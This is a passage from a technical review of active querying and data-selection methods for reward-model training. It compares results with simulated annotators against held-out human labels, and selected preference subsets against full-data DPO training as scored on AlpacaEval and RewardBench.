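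The advantage of double Thompson sampling grew with the number of queries. Dwaracherla and colleagues raise the possibility that with billions of interactions the advantage could reach several orders of magnitude and bring forward "superhuman creativity" by decades. The experiment gives little support for that extrapolation. After pretraining, the simulator learned about human preferences only from Anthropic's data, which Mukherjee and colleagues put at 161,000 questions with two answers each. A billion queries to the simulator would reveal its rewards more precisely, but they couldn't add any new information about people. The learning curves also appeared to level off within the experiment, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the learner's reward model.

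*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al.) later extended this work to a larger system, but again used one reward model for both labels and scores instead of collecting new human judgments.

### The reference in three other studies

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used publicly available reward models, which they call "golden", both as annotators and as a stand-in for the truth. They compared eight selection methods on prompts from Anthropic's data, with responses from three language models. The learner was a small network that took a numerical summary of each prompt and response as input. For each of 2,000 test prompts, they generated 500 responses and measured how closely the learner's ranking followed the golden model's. They also recorded the golden model's score for the response the learner ranked first.

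Two versions of D-optimal design did best on both measures. They apply the design to the features in the last layer of the learner's network and weight each pair by p(1 − p), the uncertainty of its outcome. A design like that of Mukherjee and colleagues, without this weight, did worse. Mukherjee and colleagues had tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit with two answers per question. One possible reason is that the weight can't matter much under their assumptions, which limit reward differences to at most 2. Probabilities then stay between 12% and 88%, so p(1 − p) varies by a factor of only 2.4.

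Shen and colleagues also found that every method learned faster when it could compare responses to different prompts. This result may depend heavily on using a model as the annotator. A reward model gives any response a number, so it can compare a recipe with an apology, while a person might not have a stable preference between them. If the golden model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, its training data also contain no information about how rewards compare across prompts.

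In their experiments with simulated labels, Kveton and colleagues used images instead of text. They took two standard image collections, chose one class as preferred, and paired random images from that class with images from other classes. They fitted a logistic regression to these pairs and used it to generate a noisy label for each of 65,536 pairs. They treated a DPO fit to all 65,536 labeled pairs as the right answer, rather than the regression that generated the labels. With this full-data target, the score leaves out the full fit's own noise, even though the parameters that produced the labels were available.

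With fewer than 8,192 labels, their best method, ADPO+, got the largest error on any pair as low as random choice did with 32,768. ADPO+ first fits a model to all the labels, which in this experiment is the same calculation that produces the target, and then uses that fit to work out how uncertain each pair is. The related method ADPO uses only the labels it has queried, so its results are a better guide to active querying. ADPO came second on the largest error, and with larger label budgets it beat random choice and the other two competitors on all three error measures.

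Das and colleagues ran one experiment on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to label which of two continuations was more positive. The pool contained 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the 5% that APO chose predicted the classifier's preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained two language models, one with a reward model trained on an APO-chosen 10% of the pairs and the other with a reward model trained on a random 40%. The classifier rated the APO model's output as more positive about 60% of the time. A sentiment classifier is a reasonable reference because the stated goal is positive text, but the result is weak evidence about tasks where people's standards are harder to define.

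In a further experiment on Anthropic's data, Das and colleagues treated a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the true reward and used it to build the training pool. They grouped pairs by the model's score for the response marked as chosen in the dataset minus its score for the rejected one. Pairs with a difference between −1 and 1 made up about 43% of the grouped pairs but 56% of the training pool. They say they wanted a pool in which careful selection would matter and random selection would probably do worse. No group includes pairs in which the rejected response scored more than 1 higher than the chosen one, so the pool lacks the clearest conflicts between the reward model and the recorded labels.

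APO did better than random choice in two tests after this training. The first measured accuracy on held-out labels, using the dataset's own chosen and rejected responses. In the second, the Mistral reward model compared the output of the finished language models and rated APO's better about 60% of the time. The accuracy result is more independent because the reward model also shaped the pool.

### When the assumed model is true by construction

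A simulated annotator can't have preferences that its model can't express. Suppose two answers have nearly the same values for all 36 features, but one gives a wrong date, and 90% of people prefer the correct answer. The fitted model gives both answers about the same reward, so its simulated raters split about evenly. A learner that can't tell the answers apart is barely penalized in the simulation, but it predicts which one people prefer no better than chance.

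The learner and the simulated annotator are most alike in the work of Mukherjee and colleagues and in the image experiments of Kveton and colleagues, where both use the same features and essentially the same formula. Dwaracherla and colleagues deliberately made them less alike by giving the simulator a much larger language model than the learner's, because people may behave in more complex ways than the learner can represent. This exposes the learner to some errors of its own, but the simulated labels still follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the experiment still treats them as correct where the simulator is wrong about people.

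Simulation can especially favor optimal designs, because these concentrate queries on the pairs that would be most informative under the assumed model. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, whether it is 100 or 400 words longer, and that a pool contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair. A researcher assumes that the log-odds of preferring the longer answer rise in proportion to the difference in length. When fitted to the whole pool, this model predicts that people prefer the longer answer 57% of the time when the difference is 100 words and 77% of the time when it is 400.

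If the fitted model answers the queries, a label on a long difference carries about 12 times as much information as a label on a short one. Querying only long differences therefore takes fewer labels than choosing queries at random, with a sample-efficiency ratio of about 1.8. With real people, the same design would end up predicting 56% for the short differences, and random choice would predict 57%. The true figure is 73%, and more labels wouldn't fix either prediction. The simulation would show a large saving because its annotators, unlike real people, follow the proportional rule.

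Simulated raters also follow a strict rule about how preferences combine. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. People may judge A and B on accuracy but A and C on tone, in which case no single set of rewards will reproduce their choices. The simulated labels on close pairs may also be unrealistic. A simulated rater's answer depends only on the small difference in reward, whereas a person who sees little difference may choose the longer answer or the one on the left. Methods that select uncertain pairs would collect many labels of this kind.

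A lead in simulation can shrink when learners are compared against human labels. Suppose learner A agrees with the simulator's preferred response on 95% of pairs and learner B on 85%, and that this response matches the human label 75% of the time, including on the pairs the learners get wrong. When a learner disagrees with the simulator, it matches the human label only if the simulator doesn't. A therefore matches 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5% of human labels and B matches 67.5%, so A's lead falls from 10 points to 5.

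In general, the lead shrinks to 2q − 1 times its size, where q is how often the simulator matches people on the pairs that separate the learners. q is probably lower than the simulator's average over all pairs, because the pairs that separate the learners are likely to be close. If q is 55%, a lead of 10 points becomes 1 point, and if q is below 50%, the learners' order reverses. Dwaracherla and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 75%, but we can't infer q from that figure. It also doesn't mean that their simulator is wrong about people a quarter of the time, since some of the misses will be inconsistent human labels that no model could predict.

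A related problem is that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested their simulator on the responses in Anthropic's dataset but used it to judge the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano. A learner that picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses is more likely to find those that the simulator overrates. Better exploration could make this worse because the learner would learn the simulator's errors sooner.

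### What happened when the labels came from elsewhere

Kveton and colleagues also tested their methods on 5,000 prompts from Nectar with two responses each, using the dataset's own record of which response was better instead of simulated labels. They trained two language models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3. ADPO+ was still clearly the best on two measures of how confidently the trained model separated the better response from the worse one. The pattern was least clear in accuracy, the share of pairs the model put in the right order. Kveton and colleagues think this is because many of the responses were of similar quality, so small changes in the model could reverse their order.

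This is weak evidence that selection helps less outside simulation. The labels came from GPT-4, and the two kinds of experiment also differ in model type and pool size. Accuracy was computed on all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training, so it doesn't measure how well the models would do on new prompts. At the largest budget shown, 4,096 labels, about 82% of the test pairs were also training pairs, which left little room for the methods to differ in accuracy.

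Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, extended the design of Mukherjee and colleagues to cases where the annotator ranks only a few of the available answers at a time. In their simulations, they drew the weights θ* at random instead of fitting them to data, so the simulated annotators' preferences were not based on real people's. They then replaced the simulated rankings with rankings from two collections of search results. Their design again had a lower ranking loss than random choice.

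For this second test, however, Thekumparampil and colleagues switched from 10-number summaries of the text to richer ones with 1,024 numbers, so that the features could capture the true ranking. The answers also had no noise, because they came from one fixed ranking per question. The test therefore shows that the design can work with rankings the assumed model didn't generate if the features are good enough, but it doesn't show how well the design would have worked with the small feature sets used in the simulations.

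### What the simulations establish

These experiments do support the claim that a good design can estimate preferences from far fewer labels than random selection needs, if the preferences follow the assumed model. Theory alone doesn't show how large the reduction is. The error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues prove for ranking feedback contains a factor of K⁶, where K is the number of answers, and they have no matching lower bound. With five answers, that factor is 15,625. Because such guarantees are loose, simulations are used to measure how many queries a design needs.

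Simulations with real questions also show how common the situations are in which random choice does badly. Das and colleagues prove that random choice can leave a large error no matter how it picks the responses. Their proof uses a pool like the one Mukherjee and colleagues describe, in which a single prompt differs from all the others. But they measure the error on the worst prompt, and in a pool of 10,000 prompts the learner would be wrong about only that one. Mukherjee and colleagues found a substantial improvement in average ranking loss with features from real questions, which suggests that useful information is unevenly spread in ordinary pools too, at least after the features are projected to 10 or 6 dimensions.

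Because researchers know the simulator's exact preference probabilities, they can also see why a method fails. Dwaracherla and colleagues followed a single prompt for which the simulator preferred one response 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling favored the wrong response at some early points, but its ensemble remained uncertain and it eventually recovered. A method without uncertainty estimates settled on the wrong response. With human annotators, a researcher would need about 170 independent judgments on that one pair to distinguish 57.5% from an even split.

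The researchers identify work that remains to be done. Mukherjee and colleagues plan to apply their design to reward models for large language models and evaluate it there. Thekumparampil and colleagues suggest trying higher-dimensional features, which would make their method usable for training language models. Shen and colleagues ask whether the features that best capture human values differ from those that language models learn for generating text. Dwaracherla and colleagues propose better uncertainty estimates, training more of the language model and extending the method to longer conversations, but they don't propose replacing the simulator with human raters.

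## Tests on human labels already collected

Researchers can test active querying on human labels without hiring new annotators. They hide the labels in an existing human-labelled dataset and reveal each one only when the method selects that pair. They then score the trained model on held-out labels from the same dataset. Unlike simulated annotators, the people who gave these labels might not follow the model that the researchers assume. The main restriction is that the method can select only pairs already in the dataset.

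### Independent labels, but not fresh ones

A held-out label comes from a separate judgment, so its random errors are independent of those in the training labels. But a bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, affects both sets of labels, because the raters, instructions and kinds of prompt are usually the same. Researchers who collect fresh human judgments can instead choose new raters, prompts from actual users and responses written by the trained models.

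The earlier example of estimating a single percentage shows how this affects the scores. The human target was 60%, and the pool's annotators centred on 62%. If we test a subset fit against the average of many held-out labels from the same annotators, its expected score is

squared distance = V_S + (b_S − b_N)²,

plus the sampling error of the held-out labels, which is the same for every fit. The distance to the full fit had V_S − V_N in place of V_S.

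| Fit | Squared distance to full fit | Squared distance to held-out labels | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Random quarter | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Better-designed quarter | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Quarter with bad labels removed | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The full fit no longer gets a perfect score by construction, so a subset can in principle beat it. But the three subsets rank in the same order as before. The cleaned quarter has the lowest human error of the three but still ranks last, because the held-out labels share the bias that the cleaning reduced.

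Researchers can make the test stricter by keeping all of a rater's labels on one side of the split, or by testing on a different kind of prompt. Using one dataset too often weakens the test, because if researchers try many selection rules on the same pairs, some will come out ahead because of peculiarities of those pairs. Mukherjee, Dwaracherla, Das, Shen and their colleagues all worked with Anthropic's data, as did Zhao and Jun.

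### The ceiling set by disagreement

Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can score on held-out labels. Suppose that a test set has one label per pair, from a rater chosen at random, and that a share m of raters would prefer the more popular response. A model that isn't told who the rater was can do no better than predict the popular response every time, and it will then be right with probability m. Two raters agree if they both pick the popular response or both pick the other one, so

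agreement = m² + (1 − m)².

If two raters agree 70% of the time, m is about 0.82, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. We should then expect no model to exceed about 82% accuracy on single labels, however much data it learns from.

The ceiling is that high only if all the pairs are equally contested. If raters are instead unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, two raters still agree 70% of the time. But the best possible accuracy is then also 70%, because a model can only guess on the evenly split pairs. With an agreement rate of 70%, the ceiling is therefore between 70% and 82%.

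Even a model fitted to one person's tastes and tested on that person's labels has a ceiling. If the answers behind the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were independent, the same formula puts that ceiling at 80%. Using the majority vote of several raters as the test label raises the ceiling. With three raters per pair, it rises from 82% to about 91%, although the labels for pairs on which people are evenly split are still a guess.

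Label noise also shrinks one model's lead over another, as a simulator's errors about people did. If m is 82%, a 10-point lead in picking the popular response becomes 6.4 points when measured against single labels. A selection method can therefore improve a model noticeably and still gain only a point or two on held-out labels.

### Querying where models disagree

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised asking people to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagree. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Three reward models predicted which clip in each candidate pair a person would prefer, and the program queried the tenth of the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

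Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement queries with random ones using simulated labels, which favoured whichever clip earned more reward in the task. Gleave and Irving (2022) later summarised the results in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, reporting that disagreement queries improved sample efficiency on about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and noted that it made performance worse on some tasks. They also trained on labels from human contractors, but with disagreement queries and only one run per task, so their experiments don't show whether disagreement queries beat random ones when people answer.

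The human labels were often less useful than the simulated ones. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better. On most of the Atari games, results with human labels were similar to or slightly worse than results with the same number of simulated labels, and often comparable to results with 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the contractors' uneven pace as possible reasons. The uneven pace concentrated too many labels on a few kinds of situation, which wouldn't happen with a simulated annotator that answers at once.

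Gleave and Irving tried disagreement queries on human labels and found no benefit. Their pool held 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They fine-tuned several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model, giving each copy a new final layer and training it on its own random half of the labels. At every step they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair the selection rule ranked highest, until they had 4,096 labels.

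One rule took the pair on which the copies' predictions varied most, as Christiano and colleagues had done. Another took the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to even. The last, a form of Thompson sampling, picked a copy at random and took the pair to which that copy gave the highest reward. None of the rules significantly beat random choice on held-out labels, with either 1,024 or 4,096 training labels. The result was the same on summaries of news articles, a slightly stricter test because the documents differ from those in training.

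The experiment left little room for a difference to appear. When Gleave and Irving trained the same model on all the pairs, it matched 61.8% of the held-out labels (95% confidence interval ±3 points, five runs). Guessing would match 50%, and training on 4,096 random pairs already closes some of that gap. Unless selection could beat the full data, it could add at most a few points, which five runs might miss. Something besides label noise also limited accuracy, since a larger model trained by Stiennon and colleagues had matched about 71% of labels on part of the dataset.

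To find out why the rules had failed, Gleave and Irving used a simulated annotator fitted to all the human labels. They trained an ensemble on a sample of its answers and checked whether the members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble was most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

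The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor even when a model supplied the labels, so inconsistent raters can't fully explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward models from scratch and on a different kind of task, so we can't attribute the difference between the two studies to human labels alone. Gleave and Irving add that summarisation is a narrow task, on which random choice may be an unusually strong baseline.

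### Querying near ties

Zhao and Jun report a more favourable result on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, with frozen weights to turn the text into numbers, and trained only a linear layer that converts those numbers into a reward. In each round, the selection method chose 50 pairs and received their labels. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with a new random split between training and test pairs.

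Their rule ranks each pair by the half-width of the confidence interval for its reward difference, minus the size of the estimated difference. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.3. A pair with an estimate of 2 and a half-width of 1 scores −1, because its interval is entirely above zero and the better response is already clear. Rules that use only the interval's width, including APO, would choose the second pair.

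The new method maintained higher held-out accuracy than random choice, APO, a D-optimal design and two other rules. The D-optimal design started well but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which takes the pairs with the smallest estimated differences, started slowly but eventually came close to the new method. The new method combines the signals used by the D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling, which may be why it did well throughout.

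The 50 runs make it unlikely that the ranking depends on a lucky split. They don't test whether it would hold with other raters, because every run uses the same recorded preference for each pair. An interval computed from such runs measures only the variation between splits of one dataset, so it will be too narrow for predicting new annotators' judgments.

Held-out accuracy is also a poor measure of what this method is designed to do. Zhao and Jun aim to identify the better response in every pair, however close. On pairs where 52% of raters prefer one response, a model that always picks that response will match 52% of labels, and a model that always picks the other will match 48%. The method uses much of its labeling budget on close pairs, where even complete success would barely change the score. Most users would also hardly notice the difference.

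In a second test, Zhao and Jun checked whether the trained reward models could pick good answers. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote eight responses, and each reward model chose its favourite. Two much stronger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then scored the choices. Zhao and Jun measured the improvement over a rival method as

100 × (new method − rival) / (rival − random response).

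Suppose a random response scores 1.0 on average, the rival's choices score 3.0 and the new method's score 3.1. The improvement is then 5%. If the rival's choices scored only 1.5, the same gain of 0.1 would count as 20%, so the measure can make a small gain over a weak rival look large. The new method scored higher on average than all five rivals, at three label budgets and with both judges, but some confidence intervals included zero. The margin over the D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. Both judges were themselves models, so this test is weaker evidence about people's preferences than the held-out labels are.

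Uncertainty sampling did far worse in Zhao and Jun's test on synthetic data. They built a pool of 100 pairs in which 40 were close and depended on the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling used most of its queries on those 40 and learned little about the rest, so it finished well behind every other method. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the synthetic one used a different version of Zhao and Jun's own algorithm and a different score, the share of pairs whose better response the method could identify with confidence. But a researcher with only the synthetic results would have ruled out a method that came close to the best on human labels.

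### The same methods with simulated and human answers

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports the clearest divergence found so far, from running the same methods on both kinds of label. Its 12 tasks involve simulated walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. The annotator compares two short stretches of movement, and a small network learns a reward that explains the answers.

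They compared five ways to represent uncertainty about that network. Their own method, PreferenceEKF, updates 200 combinations of the network's parameters with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for revising an estimate as new measurements arrive. The deep ensemble trains five separate networks. Dropout randomly switches off parts of one network to produce varying predictions. The Laplace method approximates the range of plausible parameters with a bell curve around the best fit, and last-layer MCMC randomly samples plausible values for the final layer only.

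Each method had a random version and an active version. The active version chose the pair whose answer would be most informative about the parameters. For example, if half the plausible networks give the first option a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. It provides none if all the networks give that option a 50% chance, because their predictions are the same.

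In the main experiment, a program answered the queries by calculating the reward that each stretch of movement earned in the task and drawing a label from the Bradley–Terry formula. These labels favoured the worse option in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Every method began with 8 labelled pairs and then chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. Zhou and Biyik measured the probability the model gave to the labels of 3,000 test pairs and averaged this over the course of learning. They repeated the experiment with 12 random seeds.

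They then replaced the program's answers with crowd-sourced human labels from an existing dataset, covering all 12 tasks but with only five seeds.

| Method | Active minus random, simulated answers | p-value | Active better than random with human labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | No |
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | No |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | No |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | No |
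| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 | No |

Active querying significantly beat random choice for the deep ensemble, Laplace and last-layer MCMC when the answers were simulated. With human labels, no active version beat its random counterpart, and none of the models predicted the labels well.

Fewer seeds make a real gain easier to miss, but they probably don't explain the whole change. In simulation, the deep ensemble's gain was 4.9 times the standard deviation between runs, which would be obvious with five seeds. Last-layer MCMC's gain was 1.9 times the standard deviation, which would probably still show. Laplace's was 0.9 times, which five seeds could easily miss. This assumes that runs vary no more with human labels than with simulated ones.

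Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd workers had different preferences, which their methods couldn't represent because each assumes a single annotator. They didn't test this explanation, which could be done by running the methods on one worker's labels at a time. If the workers disagreed, many pairs would be close to evenly split, and each answer would carry less information than the program's answers did. With only 68 labels, the models may have learned too little for good selection to make a difference. In that case, the budget was too small, and active querying might still help with several thousand labels.

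The workers may also have judged something other than the task's reward. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching the robot can't see torque. A formula that simulates preferences can use such quantities, and it applies the same weights every time. Both features make simulated preferences easier to learn from a few dozen answers.

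This study simulated the annotator with the reward written into each task, not with a model fitted to human labels, so the result doesn't directly show how far a full-data fit would have misled the researchers. A simulator fitted to the crowd's labels would at least have reproduced some of the crowd's disagreement, and might have predicted the disappointing result. The study does show that a large and statistically clear advantage over random choice can disappear when people supply the answers.

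Even in simulation, the advantage of active querying depended on the selection rule. With two simpler rules, one based on disagreement and the other on the overall uncertainty of the answer, the active versions of PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC didn't beat their random versions. Zhou and Biyik also used the learned rewards to train robots. All the methods led to similar behaviour, even though they differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, so active querying improved only the prediction score.

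Active querying can also appear to do badly for reasons unrelated to selection. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used 990 conversations with a language model, each judged for safety by about 73 people. Uncertainty sampling scored 46.2 on F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each answer category equal weight, while random choice scored 59.1. But if the paper's rule for the number of conversations per round applied to these runs, a single round would have covered the entire training set of about 790. Both methods would then have selected every conversation, and the 13-point gap would mostly reflect chance in three small test sets. A second score, which compares the predicted and actual spread of opinion, was almost identical for the two methods.

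### Whether these tests understate the gains

Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, examine tests that hide existing labels and then reveal them. They call this simulation, although the labels come from people. They ask why active learning so often fails to beat random selection in these tests, and suggest that the tests may understate how well it could work in practice.

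They argue in part that items in published datasets resemble one another more than raw data would, because researchers often filter the text and discard items on which annotators disagreed. Any two subsets then train similar models, and random choice is already a simple way to get a varied sample. Selection would have more opportunity to improve on random choice in a pool with many near-duplicates and a few rare, informative items.

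Noisy datasets can also hide the benefit of active methods. Models tend to be uncertain about mislabeled or garbled items, so uncertainty-based methods pick them repeatedly. In a real project, someone could notice these items and remove them. Margatina and Aletras cite work by Snijders and colleagues on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Active methods did poorly in that work until the researchers removed outliers from the pool, after which the methods beat random selection.

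Tests on preference data already collected may also understate the benefit of selection because they are limited to the pairs in the dataset. Gleave and Irving point out that a program could generate new pairs of summaries more informative than any of these. Their rules chose one pair from 16 at each step, whereas the simulated annotator of Dwaracherla and colleagues could judge any of the 4,950 pairs among 100 responses to a prompt. The narrower choice, rather than the human answers, may therefore explain some of the difference between the two kinds of result.

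Margatina and Aletras also give reasons why the tests might overstate the gains. Researchers usually start from a small labelled set with a balanced mix of labels, which they can arrange only because they already know the labels. Known labels also affect selective sampling, one of the rival methods in Zhao and Jun's experiments. Zhao and Jun describe each pair by the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so the true difference is always positive. Selective sampling takes the first pair whose confidence interval extends below 0.1, so it treats positive and negative differences differently. With unlabelled pairs, nobody would know which response to subtract from the other. Knowing the labels didn't help selective sampling much, since Zhao and Jun's method beat it by a wider margin than any other rival in the test with eight responses.

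The data may also suit only the model that selected it. Margatina and Aletras describe experiments by Lowell and colleagues in which labels chosen with one kind of network trained another kind less well than randomly chosen labels did. Developers often keep preference datasets after replacing the models used to build them, so saving money on labels for the current model could leave them with a worse dataset for the next one. Most tests on hidden labels use the same model for selection and scoring, so they can't detect this problem.

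Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that these tests understate the benefit of active querying, but they present this as a hypothesis. It fits the failure of Gleave and Irving's methods better than the failure of Zhou and Biyik's. If a tidy pool were the problem, active querying should also have done poorly with the simulated answers in Zhou and Biyik's tasks, unless the crowd-sourced pool offered much less choice.

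The tests also count labels rather than the time annotators spend giving them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three common assumptions in active learning: each item has one true label, the annotator always gives it, and every item takes the same effort to label. None of these holds for human preferences. Close pairs probably take longer to judge, and if the chosen pairs take 50% longer than random ones, a sample-efficiency ratio of 1.5 saves no working time.

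Gruber and colleagues also distinguish mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion, which call for different spending on labels. Asking more people about the same pair averages out mistakes. If people have different tastes, a developer also has to decide whom to ask and whether to predict the majority's choice or the spread of opinion. With only one label per pair, a researcher can't tell whether mistakes or differences of opinion lowered a score, and can't go back to the raters to ask.

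A direct comparison would start every selection method from the same pool and have separate annotators label what each method chose. Margatina and Aletras consider this too expensive for academic research. They also note that researchers can retrain a badly trained model but can spend an annotation budget only once.

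## Subsets compared with full-data training by benchmarks and AI judges

Several studies report that a model trained on a small, selected part of a preference dataset does as well as or better than one trained on all of it. They compare the two models using a benchmark or an AI judge.

### What the studies kept and how it scored

Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins. They compute the external margin with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and the implicit margin with a small Llama model that they trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the pool. Their main pool is UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of AI responses, and they keep 6,000 of them. They train a larger model on those pairs with DPO and score it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. The benchmark gives a raw win rate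 and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the length-controlled win rate was 19.5% for the selected tenth, 17.3% for the full data and 12.3% for a random tenth.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts instead of pairs. A language model writes five responses to each prompt, and the same Skywork reward model estimates how likely each response is to be preferred to each of the others. The preference variance measures how far these probabilities spread around 50%. For two responses and a probability of 90%, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. It is zero if every probability is 50%. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 37.0%,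 while the model trained on all the prompts peaked at 36.5%. A developer could apply this rule before paying any annotators because it doesn't use preference labels, whereas the margins used by Deng and colleagues depend on which response won.

Guo and colleagues also justify their rule theoretically, by proving that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, measured with the model's own implicit rewards. But when DPO training starts, the model is identical to its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every prompt has zero variance. The bound would then imply that no prompt can change the model, yet training does change it. The proof treats the preferred and rejected responses as two interchangeable draws from the model, which leaves out the information in the label. Support for the method therefore has to come from the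 experiments.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* nearly reverses Deng and colleagues' rule, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. One experiment selected pairs from Anthropic's human-labelled data and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on the selected 10% scored 0.7052, compared with 0.7108 for the full data and 0.6798 for a random 10%. Selection therefore closed about 82% of the gap between the random subset and the full data. The experiment used Anthropic's human labels only for training, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on the subset predicts the original annotators' other choices.

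| What was kept | Model trained | Score | Random subset | Selected subset | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins, 10% of UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B Base | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Largest margins, 10% of UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B Instruct | same | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Largest margins, 10% of Llama-UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B Base | same | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
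| Largest margins, 10% of Llama-UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B Instruct | same | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Largest margins, 10% | Mistral 7B Instruct | same | not reported | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| Largest margins, 10% | Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | same | not reported | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Highest variance, 10% of UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | not reported | 37.0% | 36.5% at its peak |
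| Smallest margins, 10% of Anthropic's data | Gemma 2 2B | RewardBench accuracy | 68.0% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

In Llama-UltraFeedback, a Llama model wrote the responses, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and worst of five. Deng and colleagues summarise their gains over full-data training as 3 to 8 points, but across seven combinations of model and data, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points on the length-controlled win rate and from 1.8 to 5.5 points on the raw win rate.

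### When a random subset also beats the full data

In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, again with GPT-4 as judge. On Reddit summaries, the selected pairs gave a win rate of 83%, compared with 37% for the full data and 47% for random pairs. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 92% for the selected pairs, 81% for the full data and 83% for random pairs. On two of the three datasets, 2,000 random pairs also beat the full data.

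Deng and colleagues blame harmful pairs in the pool for the full-data baseline's weaker results, but a random subset contains such pairs in the same proportion, so they can't be the whole explanation. Every run made two passes through its data at the same learning rate, so the full run on Reddit summaries made about 46 times as many updates as the subset runs. If that was too many, part of the gain over the baseline came from training less, and tuning the baseline better would remove that part. Guo and colleagues guard against this problem by testing their full-data model at regular intervals and reporting its best score.

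Random subsets also did well in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* when it trained language models with DPO and had GPT-4o judge them on AlpacaEval 2.0. On four datasets, a random tenth came within 1.5 points of the full data and twice matched or nearly matched it:

| Dataset | Random tenth | Selected tenth | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
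| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

A tenth of the data was therefore enough mostly because of these pools, and selection added about one point. Guo and colleagues don't report a random tenth to compare with their 37.0%, but one might have scored about 36%. When they compared halves of the data, the high-variance half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-controlled win rate, across two models and two datasets.

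Deng and colleagues report much larger gains over random choice in the first table, of 4.9 to 10.1 points. Those results are good evidence that selecting by margin changes what the model learns, at least as judged by GPT-4. The results are less clear on Anthropic's human-labelled data, where the selected 2,000 pairs reached 90%, the full data 92% and random pairs 84%. Pairs chosen by the Skywork margin alone reached only 82%.

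Matching the full data with a tenth of the pairs saves less than nine tenths of the computing time, because selecting those pairs requires computing a margin for every pair in the full set. In the difficulty-based study, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all the pairs.

### Opposite rules with similar results

The rationale for the difficulty-based rule is the size of the training update. DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward margin. A pair with m = 2 gets a weight of 0.12, a tie gets 0.5, and a pair with m = −2 gets 0.88. When m is negative, the selecting model assigns a higher implicit reward to the response labeled worse. The study calls such pairs undesirable because the label may be wrong, but its rule selects them first because it ranks pairs by signed margin, from lowest to highest.

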